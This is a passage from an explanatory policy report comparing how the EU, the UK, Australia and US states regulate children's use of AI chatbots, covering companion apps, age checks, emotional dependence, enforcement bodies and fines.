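Roeingh notes that the draft would ban only designs likely to make a child dependent, not companionship or emotional engagement. This is less strict than the statement by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, which was reported in Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Companies would have to predict which designs are likely to cause dependence. This is easy for a chatbot that acts upset when a child leaves but harder for one that is patient and kind every evening, and the same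 design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

The memory rule makes a companion chatbot less like a friend, but by default it would also stop a study assistant from remembering which fractions a pupil got wrong. The safety exception exists so that a chatbot remembers that a child talked about suicide the night before.

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a second law, the Digital Fairness Act, which would update consumer protection and add nearly twenty duties on digital services. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal relies heavily on the KIDS Act, and neither the Parliament nor the Council has taken a position yet.

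Both laws could take years. The DSA took a little over three years to go from proposal to full application. If the KIDS Act took as long, a child who is 12 today would be 15 by the time it applied.

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced the EU's age verification app in April 2026 (Euronews, 2026). It builds on a technical blueprint from 2025. No EU law in force requires chatbot companies to use the app. The KIDS Act would set out when services must use age verification and when age estimation is enough.

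### Who enforces the rules

Under the DSA, the Commission supervises the largest services, which now include ChatGPT, and national Digital Services Coordinators supervise the rest. The coordinator in the country where a company has its EU base usually takes the lead. National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR, and companies with an EU base also have one lead authority.

National authorities enforce most of the AI Act. The Commission's AI Office has powers over chatbots that run on their maker's own general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Under the KIDS Act, the AI Act's supervisors would also police chatbots, while the DSA's supervisors would handle social media and app stores.

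| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Chatbots covered | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: no exploiting age | In force | All | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act: disclose the machine | In force | All, unless obvious | €15 million or 3% |
| DSA: protect minors (Article 28) | In force | Those that count as online platforms, except small firms' | 6% |
| DSA: assess and reduce risks | In force for services designated earlier; ChatGPT has until January 2027 | ChatGPT's search, perhaps its chat; chatbots inside very large platforms | 6% |
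| GDPR: parental consent (Article 8) | In force | Those that rely on consent | €10 million or 2% |
| Italy: parental consent under 14 | In force | All | No separate fine |
| KIDS Act | Proposed | Companions and general chatbots that minors can use | 6% |

Where the table gives two figures, the higher one is the limit, except that smaller companies face the lower one under the AI Act. The KIDS Act figure comes from *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s* (Stanciuc, 2026). All of these limits are far above the highest fine in China's 2026 Measures. Other GDPR breaches, such as processing data without a valid justification, can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover.

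One company may answer to several regulators for the same conversation. If ChatGPT gave a 12-year-old harmful advice, the Commission could examine OpenAI's risk assessment, a data protection authority could ask how the company obtained consent, and either the AI Office or a national authority could consider whether OpenAI had broken the ban on exploiting people's vulnerability due to age. Galissaire expects the KIDS Act to make coordination between these regulators even more important.

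### The two children in the EU

No EU law stops the 12-year-old from using a general assistant for homework, but most companies' terms do. In Italy a parent must agree first. Elsewhere a parent must agree if the company relies on consent to process the child's data, because no member state may set the age of digital consent below 13. The 15-year-old can use the assistant without a parent's consent in Italy, France or Belgium, but may need it in Germany or Ireland.

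The romantic character is legal in principle for both children, but the company must not exploit their age in a way likely to cause significant harm. In Italy the 12-year-old would again need a parent's consent. If the app counts as an online platform and its maker is not a small firm, the company must also protect minors under the DSA. It would struggle to defend sexual role play with a 12-year-old under that duty. The duty would probably not apply to an app with only private conversations.

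The KIDS Act would change the rules for the companion app by giving a parent control over the 12-year-old's access and requiring the company to remove anything likely to make either child emotionally dependent. An artificial boyfriend or girlfriend would have difficulty meeting that requirement, but the draft lets the company judge first whether its product does.

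## What does the United Kingdom require?

The United Kingdom, like the EU, sets no minimum age for using a chatbot. Its main law on the subject, the Online Safety Act 2023, protects under-18s on only some chatbots, depending largely on whether the product connects users to each other, searches the web or can produce pornography. Ministers gained powers in 2026 to close that gap and have announced rules specifically for children and chatbots, but none of the new chatbot rules is in force.

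### Three chatbots under the Online Safety Act

The Act became law in October 2023. Woodhouse (2026), in *The Online Safety Act*, describes its aim as keeping all users safe from illegal content and under-18s safe from harmful content. The bill was already before Parliament when ChatGPT appeared, and its drafters were thinking of older products. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) lists three kinds of service within its scope:

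- user-to-user services, which let people share content with each other, such as social media;
- search services, which search more than one website or database;
- services that publish pornographic images, video or audio.

A chatbot that belongs to none of these categories is outside the Act.

An app such as Character.AI is a user-to-user service because its users publish characters for one another. Ofcom explained in an open letter in November 2024 that a published character's replies count as user-generated content, so the company has the same duties over them as a social network has over its users' posts.

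Under UK law, a general assistant that searches the web counts as a search service, even if each conversation is private. Unlike in the EU, such a service has specific duties to protect children, but those duties concern what users find in or through search results. If a 15-year-old asks about extreme dieting and the assistant answers from its training without searching, the company could argue that the reply is not search content.

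The third case is a companion app that gives each user one private character and does not search the web. The Act covers such an app only if it can generate pornography, and pornography that consists only of text does not count. An app that produces explicit pictures or voice messages must therefore check that its users are adults, but an app that role-plays a sexual scene with a 12-year-old only in text breaches no duty in the Act.

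### The children's safety duties

Companies in the first two categories must assess whether children are likely to use their service. A company may rule out access by children only if it already uses effective age checks. If it cannot rule this out, it must assess the risks to children of different ages and take proportionate steps to reduce them. These duties have applied since 25 July 2025, according to the law-firm guide *UK Online Safety Rules and Age Checks* (2026).

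The strictest duties concern pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. User-to-user services must prevent children of any age from encountering this content, while search services must minimise the risk that they do. User-to-user services must also protect at-risk age groups from content such as bullying and violence. Ofcom expects companies to name a person responsible for children's safety and to offer supportive information to children who have come across harmful content.

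The duties centre on content, so they are poorly suited to emotional dependence. A character that pleads with a child not to log off may never mention any of the listed subjects. The company would have to treat this behaviour under the catch-all category for content that presents a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children. Sexual role play in text on a user-to-user app falls into the same uncertain category.

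Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. It can also ask a court to restrict access to the service in the UK. The 10% limit is higher than the 6% limit in the Digital Services Act. Because of the £18 million figure, even a small companion app with little revenue could face a fine that would put it out of business.

### What counts as a "highly effective" age check

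User-to-user services that allow pornography or the other most harmful material must use age verification or age estimation that is "highly effective" at determining whether a user is a child. A service that prohibits the material for all users is exempt from this duty. Companies that publish pornography themselves have had to meet the same standard since 17 January 2025.

The Act rules out self-declaration of age. Under Ofcom's guidance, a method must be technically accurate, robust enough to work outside the laboratory and resist simple tricks, reliable in giving consistent results, and fair to different groups of people. Ofcom has not set a minimum accuracy rate, so a company must be able to justify its choice of method. Ofcom considers several methods capable of meeting the standard, including matching a face to photo identification, estimating age from a face, and checks through a bank,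 credit card or mobile phone operator, though all of them can make mistakes.

This is a stricter legal standard than China's undefined "effective measures" to identify minors. But it applies only where the Act requires age checks, so it does not cover most conversations with a homework assistant.

### The children's code

The Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, has a separate code for online services that under-18s are likely to use. It came into force in September 2020, and companies had a year to adapt. It covers closed companion apps as well as general assistants, since both process personal data.

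The children's code contains 15 standards. Companies must put the child's best interests first, collect as little data as possible and set privacy settings to high by default. They must switch off profiling by default unless they have a compelling reason not to, and they may not use design tricks that push children to give up more data. They must also establish users' ages with a level of certainty that matches the risks, or apply the code's protections to everyone.

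Breaking the code is not in itself an offence, but the Commissioner and the courts must take the code into account when they apply data protection law. Fines under that law can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. For a companion app, the code is most useful for regulating how the company uses what a child confides, for example in profiling or advertising, and it gives the Commissioner little control over how the character replies.

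The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and set the age of digital consent at 13. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 lets ministers raise that age as high as 16, either generally or for particular services, and make rules on how companies verify it.

### Closing the gap for illegal content

Ofcom said in December 2025 that any change to its powers was a matter for government and Parliament. That month Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told MPs she was "especially worried" about young people forming unhealthy relationships with AI, according to CMS's *UK weighs up tighter rules for AI chatbots amid child safety concerns* (2025). A scandal over Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, then increased the pressure. People had used it to make sexualised images of women and children without consent, and Ofcom admitted that limits in the Act left it unable to deal with the problem, according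 to Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms*.

In February 2026 the government promised to make all chatbot providers obey the Act's duties on illegal content. Lauro Fava, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’*, objected that chatbots would need tailored rules, which would complicate a law he considered already too prescriptive.

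The Crime and Policing Act 2026, passed at the end of April, gives ministers a broad power to write rules later. They can amend the Online Safety Act by regulation to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content. The power covers any internet service that can generate AI content, including services based abroad. Lorna Woods, a law professor at the University of Essex, told Tech Policy Press that the power let ministers add as many unforeseen rules as they wanted. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations but normally can't amend them.

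Andy Burnham's government, which succeeded Keir Starmer's in 2026, began to use the power on 8 December by opening a seven-week consultation, described in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The proposals cover conversational AI, media generators and coding tools, according to The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026).

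If these proposals become law, they will close only part of the gap. A closed companion chatbot would have to guard against illegal material, such as encouragement to commit suicide. The new duties would not cover advice on how to starve oneself, which is legal but which search chatbots must already try to keep away from children.

### What ministers have promised for children

The second route is the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, also passed in April. It lets ministers require companies to block or restrict children's access to an internet service or to particular features, and it expressly allows time limits. The power applies whether or not the content is illegal, so ministers can use it to address dependence.

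The government had opened a national consultation, *Growing up in the online world* (2026), on 2 March, and more than 116,000 people responded. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's June progress statement set out two rules for chatbots. Under-18s would have no access to services whose primary purpose is to provide sexual relationships. General assistants would stay open to children, but users would have to prove they were over 18 to use any features that enable sexually explicit interaction.

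Over 90% of parents who responded to the consultation also wanted a minimum age for chatbots, and 66% of children agreed. Ministers rejected the idea for general assistants, saying these help children learn and find information. Because people chose whether to respond, the percentages probably overstate support for restrictions among all families.

The department's full response in July added mandatory breaks from chatbots for everyone under 18. Experts would advise on their length and frequency. Ministers also promised stronger action on harmful mental health advice, including bans on particular services if other measures failed. Chatbots typically used in business or customer service would be exempt. The medicines regulator can already act against a chatbot that claims to diagnose or treat a mental health condition, but a companion chatbot that only comforts a child makes no such claim.

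In the foreword to that response, Kendall called the UK the first country to ban sexualised chatbots for under-18s. The claim was premature, because Australia's codes were already in force and the British ban still needs regulations. The British ban would be narrower than China's ban on virtual partners, because a romantic character without sexual content could remain available to a 12-year-old.

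Mandatory breaks will be hard to combine with the promise not to put general assistants behind an age check, because a company can't give breaks only to under-18s unless it can tell which users are under 18. It could infer age from behaviour, which would miss some children and interrupt some adults, or impose breaks on anyone who had not proved their age. The government has left the definitions to the regulations. In June it planned to lay further regulations within 12 months, and its *Fact sheet* (2026), updated in September, still included the breaks.

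The department said in July that the Online Safety Act already covered most of the chatbots children use most. That is a fair defence of the current law for homework, but the main exceptions are private companion apps, where dependence is a particular worry. Some groups asked the government to impose general duties on chatbot companies to assess and reduce risks, which would cover those apps whatever their technical design. Ministers said only that they would return to such concerns.

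### Does the under-16 social media limit reach chatbots?

Regulations laid before Parliament on 8 December would raise the minimum age for social media accounts to 16, starting on 26 May 2027. Both Houses still have to approve the regulations, and Ofcom must identify the large services they cover by 7 May, according to EconoTimes' *UK Lays Rules That Would Raise Social Media Account Age to 16* (2026).

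To meet the test explained in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Childhood first* (2026), a platform must let users view other users' content. It must also have either an infinite feed or other persuasive features, such as visible likes, together with a prominent way to interact with other users. Neither ChatGPT's ordinary chat nor a private companion app meets this test, but a companion app with an endless feed of characters and posts by other users might meet it.

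Without accounts, under-16s would also lose access to the chatbots built into the covered platforms. The government does not intend to cover messaging services such as WhatsApp, so chatbots built into them would stay available.

Companies would need highly effective age checks for this limit too, but at 16 instead of 18. Checking for 16 is harder because a credit card can show that someone is an adult but can't distinguish a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. The government asked Ofcom to advise on suitable methods by October 2026. The government has decided not to ban or age-restrict virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, but it expects platforms to detect and prevent evasion.

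| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Chatbots covered |
|---|---|---|
| Children's safety duties | In force | Those that share content between users or search the web |
| Age checks for pornography | In force | Those that can generate pornographic images, video or audio |
| Children's code | In force | All that children are likely to use |
| Illegal content duties for more chatbots | Power in force; consultation open | One-to-one chatbots now outside the Act |
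| Social media accounts from 16 | Before Parliament; planned for 26 May 2027 | Those inside covered platforms |
| Sexual chatbots and features for adults only; mandatory breaks for under-18s | Announced, not yet law | Companions and general assistants |

### The two children in the UK

UK law allows both the 12-year-old and the 15-year-old to use a general assistant for homework, although the company's terms may exclude the 12-year-old. If the company relies on consent to process data, it needs a parent's agreement for the 12-year-old but not for the 15-year-old. If the assistant searches the web, the company must reduce the risk that either child finds harmful material. Schools have separate standards from the Department for Education. The planned rules would add breaks for both children and lock any sexual features.

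Both children can legally use the romantic character today, but how well the law protects them depends on the app. If users publish characters for one another, the company must assess the risks to children and shield them from harmful content. If the app is private, text-only and unable to search the web, the Online Safety Act does not apply, and only data law and the app's own age limit protect the children. The announced rules would bar both children from an explicitly sexual app. They could still use a romantic character that never mentioned sex, as long as they took the required breaks.

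## What does Australia require?

Australia already regulates the private companion apps that fall outside the UK's Online Safety Act. Since 9 March 2026, a company whose chatbot can produce sexually explicit material, graphic violence or self-harm material has had to keep it away from under-18s, even if the chatbot neither searches the web nor connects users to each other. On 25 November 2026 Parliament passed a broader law, the Digital Duty of Care, which also covers emotional dependence, but its main duties do not apply yet. Neither set of rules creates a minimum age for using a chatbot.

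These rules are all part of the Online Safety Act 2021, and eSafety enforces them. They developed in stages, from expectations that companies could disregard to a duty backed by large fines and private lawsuits.

### Expectations and legal notices

The Basic Online Safety Expectations list steps that the government expects online services to take, such as protecting children from harmful material. Since 2024 they have also covered generative AI. The Expectations are not binding (Mallesons, *Digital duty of care*, 2026, a law firm's briefing), so a company that falls short of them breaks no law.

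The Expectations matter because eSafety can serve a legal notice requiring a company to report how it meets them. A company that ignores the notice risks a fine of up to A$825,000 a day. eSafety used this power in October 2025 to question the four companion services, but it had no power under the Expectations to fine the three that did not direct users to crisis support.

### How an industry draft becomes enforceable

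The next layer, the industry codes, is binding. Companies' trade associations write the codes, and eSafety decides whether to register them. The Act allows it to register a code only if the code provides "appropriate community safeguards", according to eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*. In July 2024, eSafety directed the industry to develop stronger protections for children, which led to the codes that now cover chatbots. The associations wrote drafts, consulted the public and discussed the text with eSafety.

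Registration makes the draft code legally binding on every company in that part of the industry, including those that did not help write it. If a company breaks a code, eSafety can direct it to comply. A company that does not follow the direction can face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

If the industry's draft is too weak, eSafety can write a binding standard itself. The first round of codes dealt with unlawful material such as child sexual abuse and pro-terror content. In that round, eSafety registered the industry's codes for most sectors but wrote its own standards for messaging services and for a broad group of websites and apps. Both standards have applied since December 2024, and the second covers generative AI that could produce such material.

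eSafety argues that an industry draft shows what companies themselves consider proportionate and feasible. That makes it harder for them to claim later that the rules are impossible to follow. The disadvantage is that the industry makes the opening offer, and the process is slow. About 20 months passed between eSafety's request and the start of the chatbot rules, while China's rules on anthropomorphic interaction services took less than seven months from published draft to entry into force.

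The second round produced nine Age-Restricted Material Codes, which cover material that is legal for adults but harmful to children. According to Mondaq's *New online safety codes require age verification for explicit content* (2025), the codes for search engines, hosting services and internet providers took effect on 27 December 2025, and the other six, including the rules for chatbots, on 9 March 2026.

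### Blocking the material or checking ages

Under the March codes, a company whose companion chatbot can generate sexually explicit, highly violent or self-harm material must confirm that users are 18 or older before they can access that material. eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online* explains that the company may check a user's age at login or only when the user asks for such material. A company that stops its chatbot from generating the material does not need to check ages.

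Blocking is usually easier for a homework assistant, because the company loses little and doesn't have to ask millions of pupils for proof of age. A companion app that earns its money from erotic role play has a stronger reason to check ages. It can put either the whole app or just the explicit features behind the age check.

The age-check method must be accurate, robust, fair and reliable. It must also comply with privacy law, and the company must consider whether the intrusion on users is proportionate. Pornography sites can no longer rely solely on users clicking a button to declare that they are over 18. Companies, not the government, run the checks.

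A social media company whose terms forbid pornography need not change anything under the codes. But the rule for companion chatbots depends on what the product can generate, so a company that chooses blocking must make it work, not just forbid the material in its terms of service. Chatbots sometimes produce material their makers have tried to prevent, especially when a user sets out to trick them, so eSafety will have to judge how many failures a company may have before it no longer counts as blocking the material.

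The codes share a weakness with the UK's duties in that they regulate content but not emotional attachment. When eSafety registered them, Commissioner Julie Inman Grant cited anecdotal reports of children as young as 10 talking to AI companions for up to five hours a day, at times sexually. The codes address the sexual conversations but don't limit how long children can spend talking to a companion. A virtual girlfriend that is affectionate but never sexually explicit can remain available to a child.

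### Using app stores and search engines against providers abroad

Many companion apps come from small companies abroad, and an Australian regulator may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or assets in the country. Rules are much easier to enforce against Apple and Google, so the codes place duties on the app stores and search engines through which Australian children find foreign products.

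App stores must ensure that apps have appropriate age ratings and must take steps to stop under-18s from downloading apps rated R18+, Australia's adults-only category. A store that does not know a user's age may have to check it. A foreign developer that ignores eSafety's letters could therefore still lose its young Australian customers, as long as the store rates the app correctly.

Search engines must blur pornography and graphic violence for users under 18 and for anyone who is not logged in. When someone searches for material on suicide or eating disorders, the first result must be a mental health service. Neither rule stops a child from opening a companion chatbot's website in a browser.

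eSafety also has the power to order gatekeepers to act in individual cases, for example by telling a search engine to remove links to the most serious illegal material. The September 2026 draft of the new law, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), extended such powers. eSafety could require app stores and search engines to remove "nudify" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, normally within 24 hours. It could also make search engines drop links to cyberbullying and intimate images, once it had ordered the removal of the material itself.

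eSafety can issue these orders itself, whereas Ofcom in the UK has to ask a court to restrict access to a service. Under the draft, a store or search engine that received an order over a nudify app could ask a tribunal to review it. These removal orders cover only particular kinds of material, not emotional dependence, so eSafety could not use them against a companion app just because children had become attached to it.

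Two smaller provisions in the draft would also help eSafety deal with foreign companies. The regulator could require a provider to name a contact person living in Australia, and any notice served on that person would count as served on the company. Its staff could also use false identities to test services, so an investigator could pose as a 12-year-old and record how a companion chatbot replied.

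### What the Digital Duty of Care adds

An independent review of the Online Safety Act concluded that the framework had not kept pace with rapid changes online, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026). The codes set out steps for companies to take against listed kinds of content. A duty of care instead makes each company responsible for finding and reducing the foreseeable risks in its own product.

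The draft required companies to ensure a safe online environment "so far as is reasonably practicable". A company would have to weigh how likely a harm is, how serious it could be, what it knows or ought to know about the harm, and which remedies are available. It would also have to consider cost and the effect on users' privacy, including whether these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. Australian workplace safety law uses much the same test, so courts have experience with it.

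The draft would require companies to protect everyone from seriously harmful material, such as encouragement of suicide. They would also have to protect children from pornography, bullying, material that promotes disordered eating, and the harmful effects of a service's design. The draft listed design features found on social media, including endless feeds, visible likes and recommendation algorithms. The list did not mention chatbots that flatter users or plead with them to keep talking, but it was open-ended and the minister could add to it.

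The final law covers AI chatbot providers, according to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*. The draft let the minister exempt services that pose little risk or have few users in Australia. Communications Minister Anika Wells gave the example of a café's website, which is easy to justify. Exempting a companion app because it has few users is harder to defend, since the app may still be dangerous to the children who use it.

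Companies must also write a risk assessment every year. Under the draft, they would repeat it before any change that could create new risks. For example, a study app would need a new assessment before giving its tutor a flirtatious personality. The company would have to identify the risks and the features that cause them, explain its countermeasures and say how well it expected them to work. eSafety could require the company to hand over the assessment within 30 days.

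### The clause on emotional intimacy

The September draft did not mention relationships with chatbots. The House of Representatives added them on 28 October, when the government accepted an amendment from the independent MP Kate Chaney. The evening before, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had said that stories of people calling a chatbot their best friend should be a "huge wake up call".

The amendment covers chatbot output or behaviour that imitates emotional closeness and also "encourages or fosters a child's dependence", where that dependence replaces human relationships. The wording comes from Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), a blog post that relays a Guardian report. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* explains that the amendment does not stop children from using chatbots.

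To show that a chatbot falls under the clause, eSafety would therefore need evidence of simulated intimacy, dependence that the chatbot encouraged or fostered, and the loss of human relationships. A character that tells a 13-year-old to skip a friend's birthday party and stay online would be a clear case. A warm and patient character is much harder to classify, because a lonely child who talks to it every night may have had few friends before using it.

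China's ban on virtual partners for minors is simpler to apply because it does not depend on how the relationship affects the child. The Australian clause is closer to the EU's proposed KIDS Act, under which the test is whether a design is likely to create dependence. But Australia's clause is narrower because the dependence must also replace human relationships.

### Fines and private lawsuits

The opposition Coalition refused to support the bill, so the Labor government needed the Greens to get it through the Senate. In return, the Greens secured a private right of action, which lets individuals sue over a breach. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reports that people will be able to claim damages for harm from social media, AI and other digital services. The earlier version had no such right. Tina Popa, a law lecturer at RMIT University quoted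 in So's *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (2026), points out that it focused on preventing harm and offered no compensation afterwards.

Families of children harmed by a chatbot would no longer have to wait for eSafety to act. They would still have to show that the company broke its duty and that the breach caused the harm. Proving this could be difficult in a case of depression or dependence, and a small company abroad might not pay even if it lost. Parents would also have to know that something went wrong, yet fewer than half of those whose children had used a companion app knew they had.

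The law sets fines of A$109 million or up to 5% of global revenue, and 5% is the larger figure for companies with revenue above about A$2.2 billion. That percentage is below the 6% in the EU's Digital Services Act and the 10% in the UK's Online Safety Act. The government said in June that it intended the highest penalties only for egregious or systemic breaches, according to Biometric Update's *Australia builds enforcement layer behind age assurance laws*.

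### When the duty starts and what happens to the codes

The Digital Duty of Care will replace the industry codes, the standards and the Basic Online Safety Expectations. Under the September draft, the new removal orders would start the day after Royal Assent, the formal approval that turns a bill into an Act. The duty would start 12 months later, when the codes would end. If the final Act keeps that timetable, the codes will protect children until about the end of 2027, and the duty, including the clause on emotional intimacy, will apply from then.

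The change could make some protections less specific. A code can require a company to put a helpline at the top of search results, while the draft allowed eSafety to publish only guidelines on how to meet the duty. Some specific rules will remain. *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the law requires users to prove their age to see pornography. The government also planned to carry elements of the codes into the new system during the transition year.

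### Are the concepts of harm too vague?

Senator Sarah Henderson, the Coalition's communications spokesperson, called the law vague and said it relied on "undefined concepts of harm". In *Coalition opposes Labor's Digital Duty of Care bill in its current form*, Henderson, Taylor and Canavan had already objected that the draft gave the communications minister too much power and did too little to protect free speech and journalism. The US government also called the requirements vague and warned that regulators might impose rigid design rules on every platform.

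The September draft partly supports Henderson's criticism. Its section on harm described what could cause harm but did not define harm. Some items on its list for children, such as pornography, were fairly clear. Others were much more open to interpretation, including "hostile attitudes towards women or gender equality" and anything else that "could inflict serious harm to a child". The minister could add items after seeking eSafety's advice.

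The government changed the wording on hostile attitudes before the bill passed. Wells said the law was about protecting children from content that promotes hatred of women, violence and coercion, not about disagreeing with feminism or expressing an opinion. Albanese denied that the law threatened free speech, and said Australians would now decide what they saw online instead of "someone in the United States". His answer is about who controls social media feeds, so it does little to settle what counts as harm.

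A good argument for leaving some of the law open is that a fixed list goes out of date. Parliament had to add dependence on chatbots only seven weeks after the government published its draft. But Henderson's criticism also applies to the new clause, because companies can recognise pornography more easily than they can tell when a child's fondness for a character has become dependence. Without detailed guidance, cautious companies might remove every affectionate character, and less careful ones might change nothing until someone sued.

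### Does the under-16 social media rule cover chatbots?

Australia's best-known age limit does not apply to ordinary chatbots. Since December 2025, certain social media platforms have had to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from having accounts. The rule covers services where people interact with each other, and a chatbot does not count as another user, so it excludes ChatGPT and private companion apps. An app such as Character.AI, where users publish characters for each other, comes closer to the definition, but the rule would cover it only if social interaction between users were a significant purpose of the app.

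As under the British plan, a 15-year-old without a social media account loses access to chatbots built into social networks but can still download a companion app designed for much more intimate conversations.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Chatbots covered | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Online Safety Expectations | In force, non-binding | Generative AI along with other online services | None for falling short; A$825,000 a day for ignoring a notice |
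| Unlawful material codes and standards | In force | Those that could produce such material | A$49.5 million |
| Age-Restricted Material Codes | In force; chatbot rules since 9 March 2026 | Those that can generate sexually explicit, highly violent or self-harm material | A$49.5 million |
| Social media accounts from 16 | In force since December 2025 | Only those inside covered platforms | A$49.5 million |
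| Digital Duty of Care | Passed 25 November 2026; main duties not yet in force | Companions and general assistants, unless exempt | A$109 million or up to 5% of global revenue |

### The two children in Australia

The 12-year-old and the 15-year-old are both allowed to use a general assistant for homework, although the company's own terms may exclude the younger child. The company must block sexually explicit and other restricted material or keep it behind an age check. The codes treat everyone under 18 alike, so both children get the same legal protection.

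The romantic character is legal for both children if it avoids restricted material. If the app can produce such material, the company must check ages before either child can reach it. If the app is rated R18+, the app store should block both children from downloading it. When the Digital Duty of Care applies, the company will also have to prevent the character from fostering a dependence that replaces the child's human relationships. Australian law will still not ban an artificial boyfriend or girlfriend outright, even for the 12-year-old.

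## What do US states require, and what limits them?

The United States has no federal law specifically on children and chatbots, so the states have made their own. Twelve had passed some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. California and New York have gone furthest. Each has a law in force that requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is a machine and to respond when a user mentions suicide. In September and October 2026 each added a second law, which restricts how a chatbot may behave with under-18s and takes effect in 2027.

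Unlike the national governments of China, the UK and Australia, US states don't have final authority over their own rules. Courts can strike the rules down under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and Congress can override them.

### Disclosure and crisis referral

New York passed the earliest of these laws in its 2025 state budget, and it took effect in November 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul said that young people turning to AI for friendship risked "poor social development and dire outcomes", according to the public radio station WSHU (2025). Companies must detect when users express suicidal thoughts and refer them to a crisis service. They must also interrupt long sessions with notices, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State* (2025). These duties are the same for users of every age.

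California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, has been in force since 1 January 2026. A company may not run a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which it must publish. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must say that the chatbot is not human. When the company knows that a user is under 18, the law adds three duties, which the lawyers Eichen and Leong summarise in *Adam's Law* (2026). The company must tell the minor that they are talking to AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit content.

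Both laws let a chatbot say nearly anything, apart from the rules on sexual content and suicide. For example, a virtual girlfriend may tell a 15-year-old that nobody else understands him, as long as a notice every three hours tells him he is talking to software.

### The trouble with "known" minors

A more basic flaw in SB 243's three extra duties is that a company owes them only to users it knows are minors. A company that never asks about age knows of very few, so it avoids duties that a rival takes on by analysing users' conversations to identify children. The law therefore rewards companies for not finding out which users are minors, and those with the most to hide benefit most.

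The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law passed in 1998, requires companies to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. Services not aimed at children have this duty only when they have actual knowledge of the child's age. This has been a weakness since 1998, because a company can easily avoid that knowledge by setting a minimum age of 13 in its terms of service and accepting whatever birth date the user types.

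The newer state laws try to remove companies' incentive to avoid learning users' ages. California will let a company choose between determining each user's age and giving everyone the protections meant for children. New York will ban certain features for every user unless the company has first checked that the user is an adult. Colorado's 2026 law, HB 26-1263, requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, and its attorney general published draft regulations in August. Washington, Oregon and Georgia have also passed chatbot laws. However, according to Eichen and Leong, the protections for minors under many state laws still depend on what the company knows or has reason to know about a user's age.

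### The bill that Newsom vetoed

In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit conversation.

In his veto message, Newsom supported the aim but argued that such broad restrictions might amount to a ban on minors using conversational AI at all. The bill's wording made this a reasonable concern. A user who tries hard enough can make almost any large language model produce harmful text, so a cautious lawyer would have found it difficult to certify that any general assistant was not "foreseeably capable" of it. Companies would probably have excluded teenagers, including those who only wanted help with an essay.

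The law that Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, which Bauer-Kahan co-authored, avoids that problem. It requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent listed behaviour, so a company does not automatically break the law if its chatbot does something on the list once despite those measures.

### California's Adam's Law

SB 1119 is known as Adam's Law, a name that recalls Adam Raine. It keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which depends on what a product can do, not how the company markets it (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026). The definition covers chatbots that give adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong conclude that some general assistants are likely to qualify. The definition excludes customer service bots, some video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants.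 The new law also exempts colleges that offer a chatbot only for education, and employers that provide one to their staff.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the duties start on 1 July. A company that excludes children only has to check ages and publish an explanation of how it does so. A company that admits them must first assess the risks of physical, financial, psychological and privacy harm and of unlawful discrimination, and take measures to reduce them. It must repeat the assessment before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot.

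For children, certain settings must be on from the start, and only a parent can change them:

- The chatbot does not carry over what the child said in earlier conversations, with some flexibility for those aged 16 and 17.
- It sends no push notifications.
- A single session lasts no longer than an hour, and the child's total time with the company's chatbots no longer than two hours a day.

These limits are stricter than China's rules for anthropomorphic interaction services, which require a reminder after two hours but set no maximum. The limits stay unchanged if no parent links an account. But they apply to each company separately, so a teenager can spend two hours on one app and then open another.

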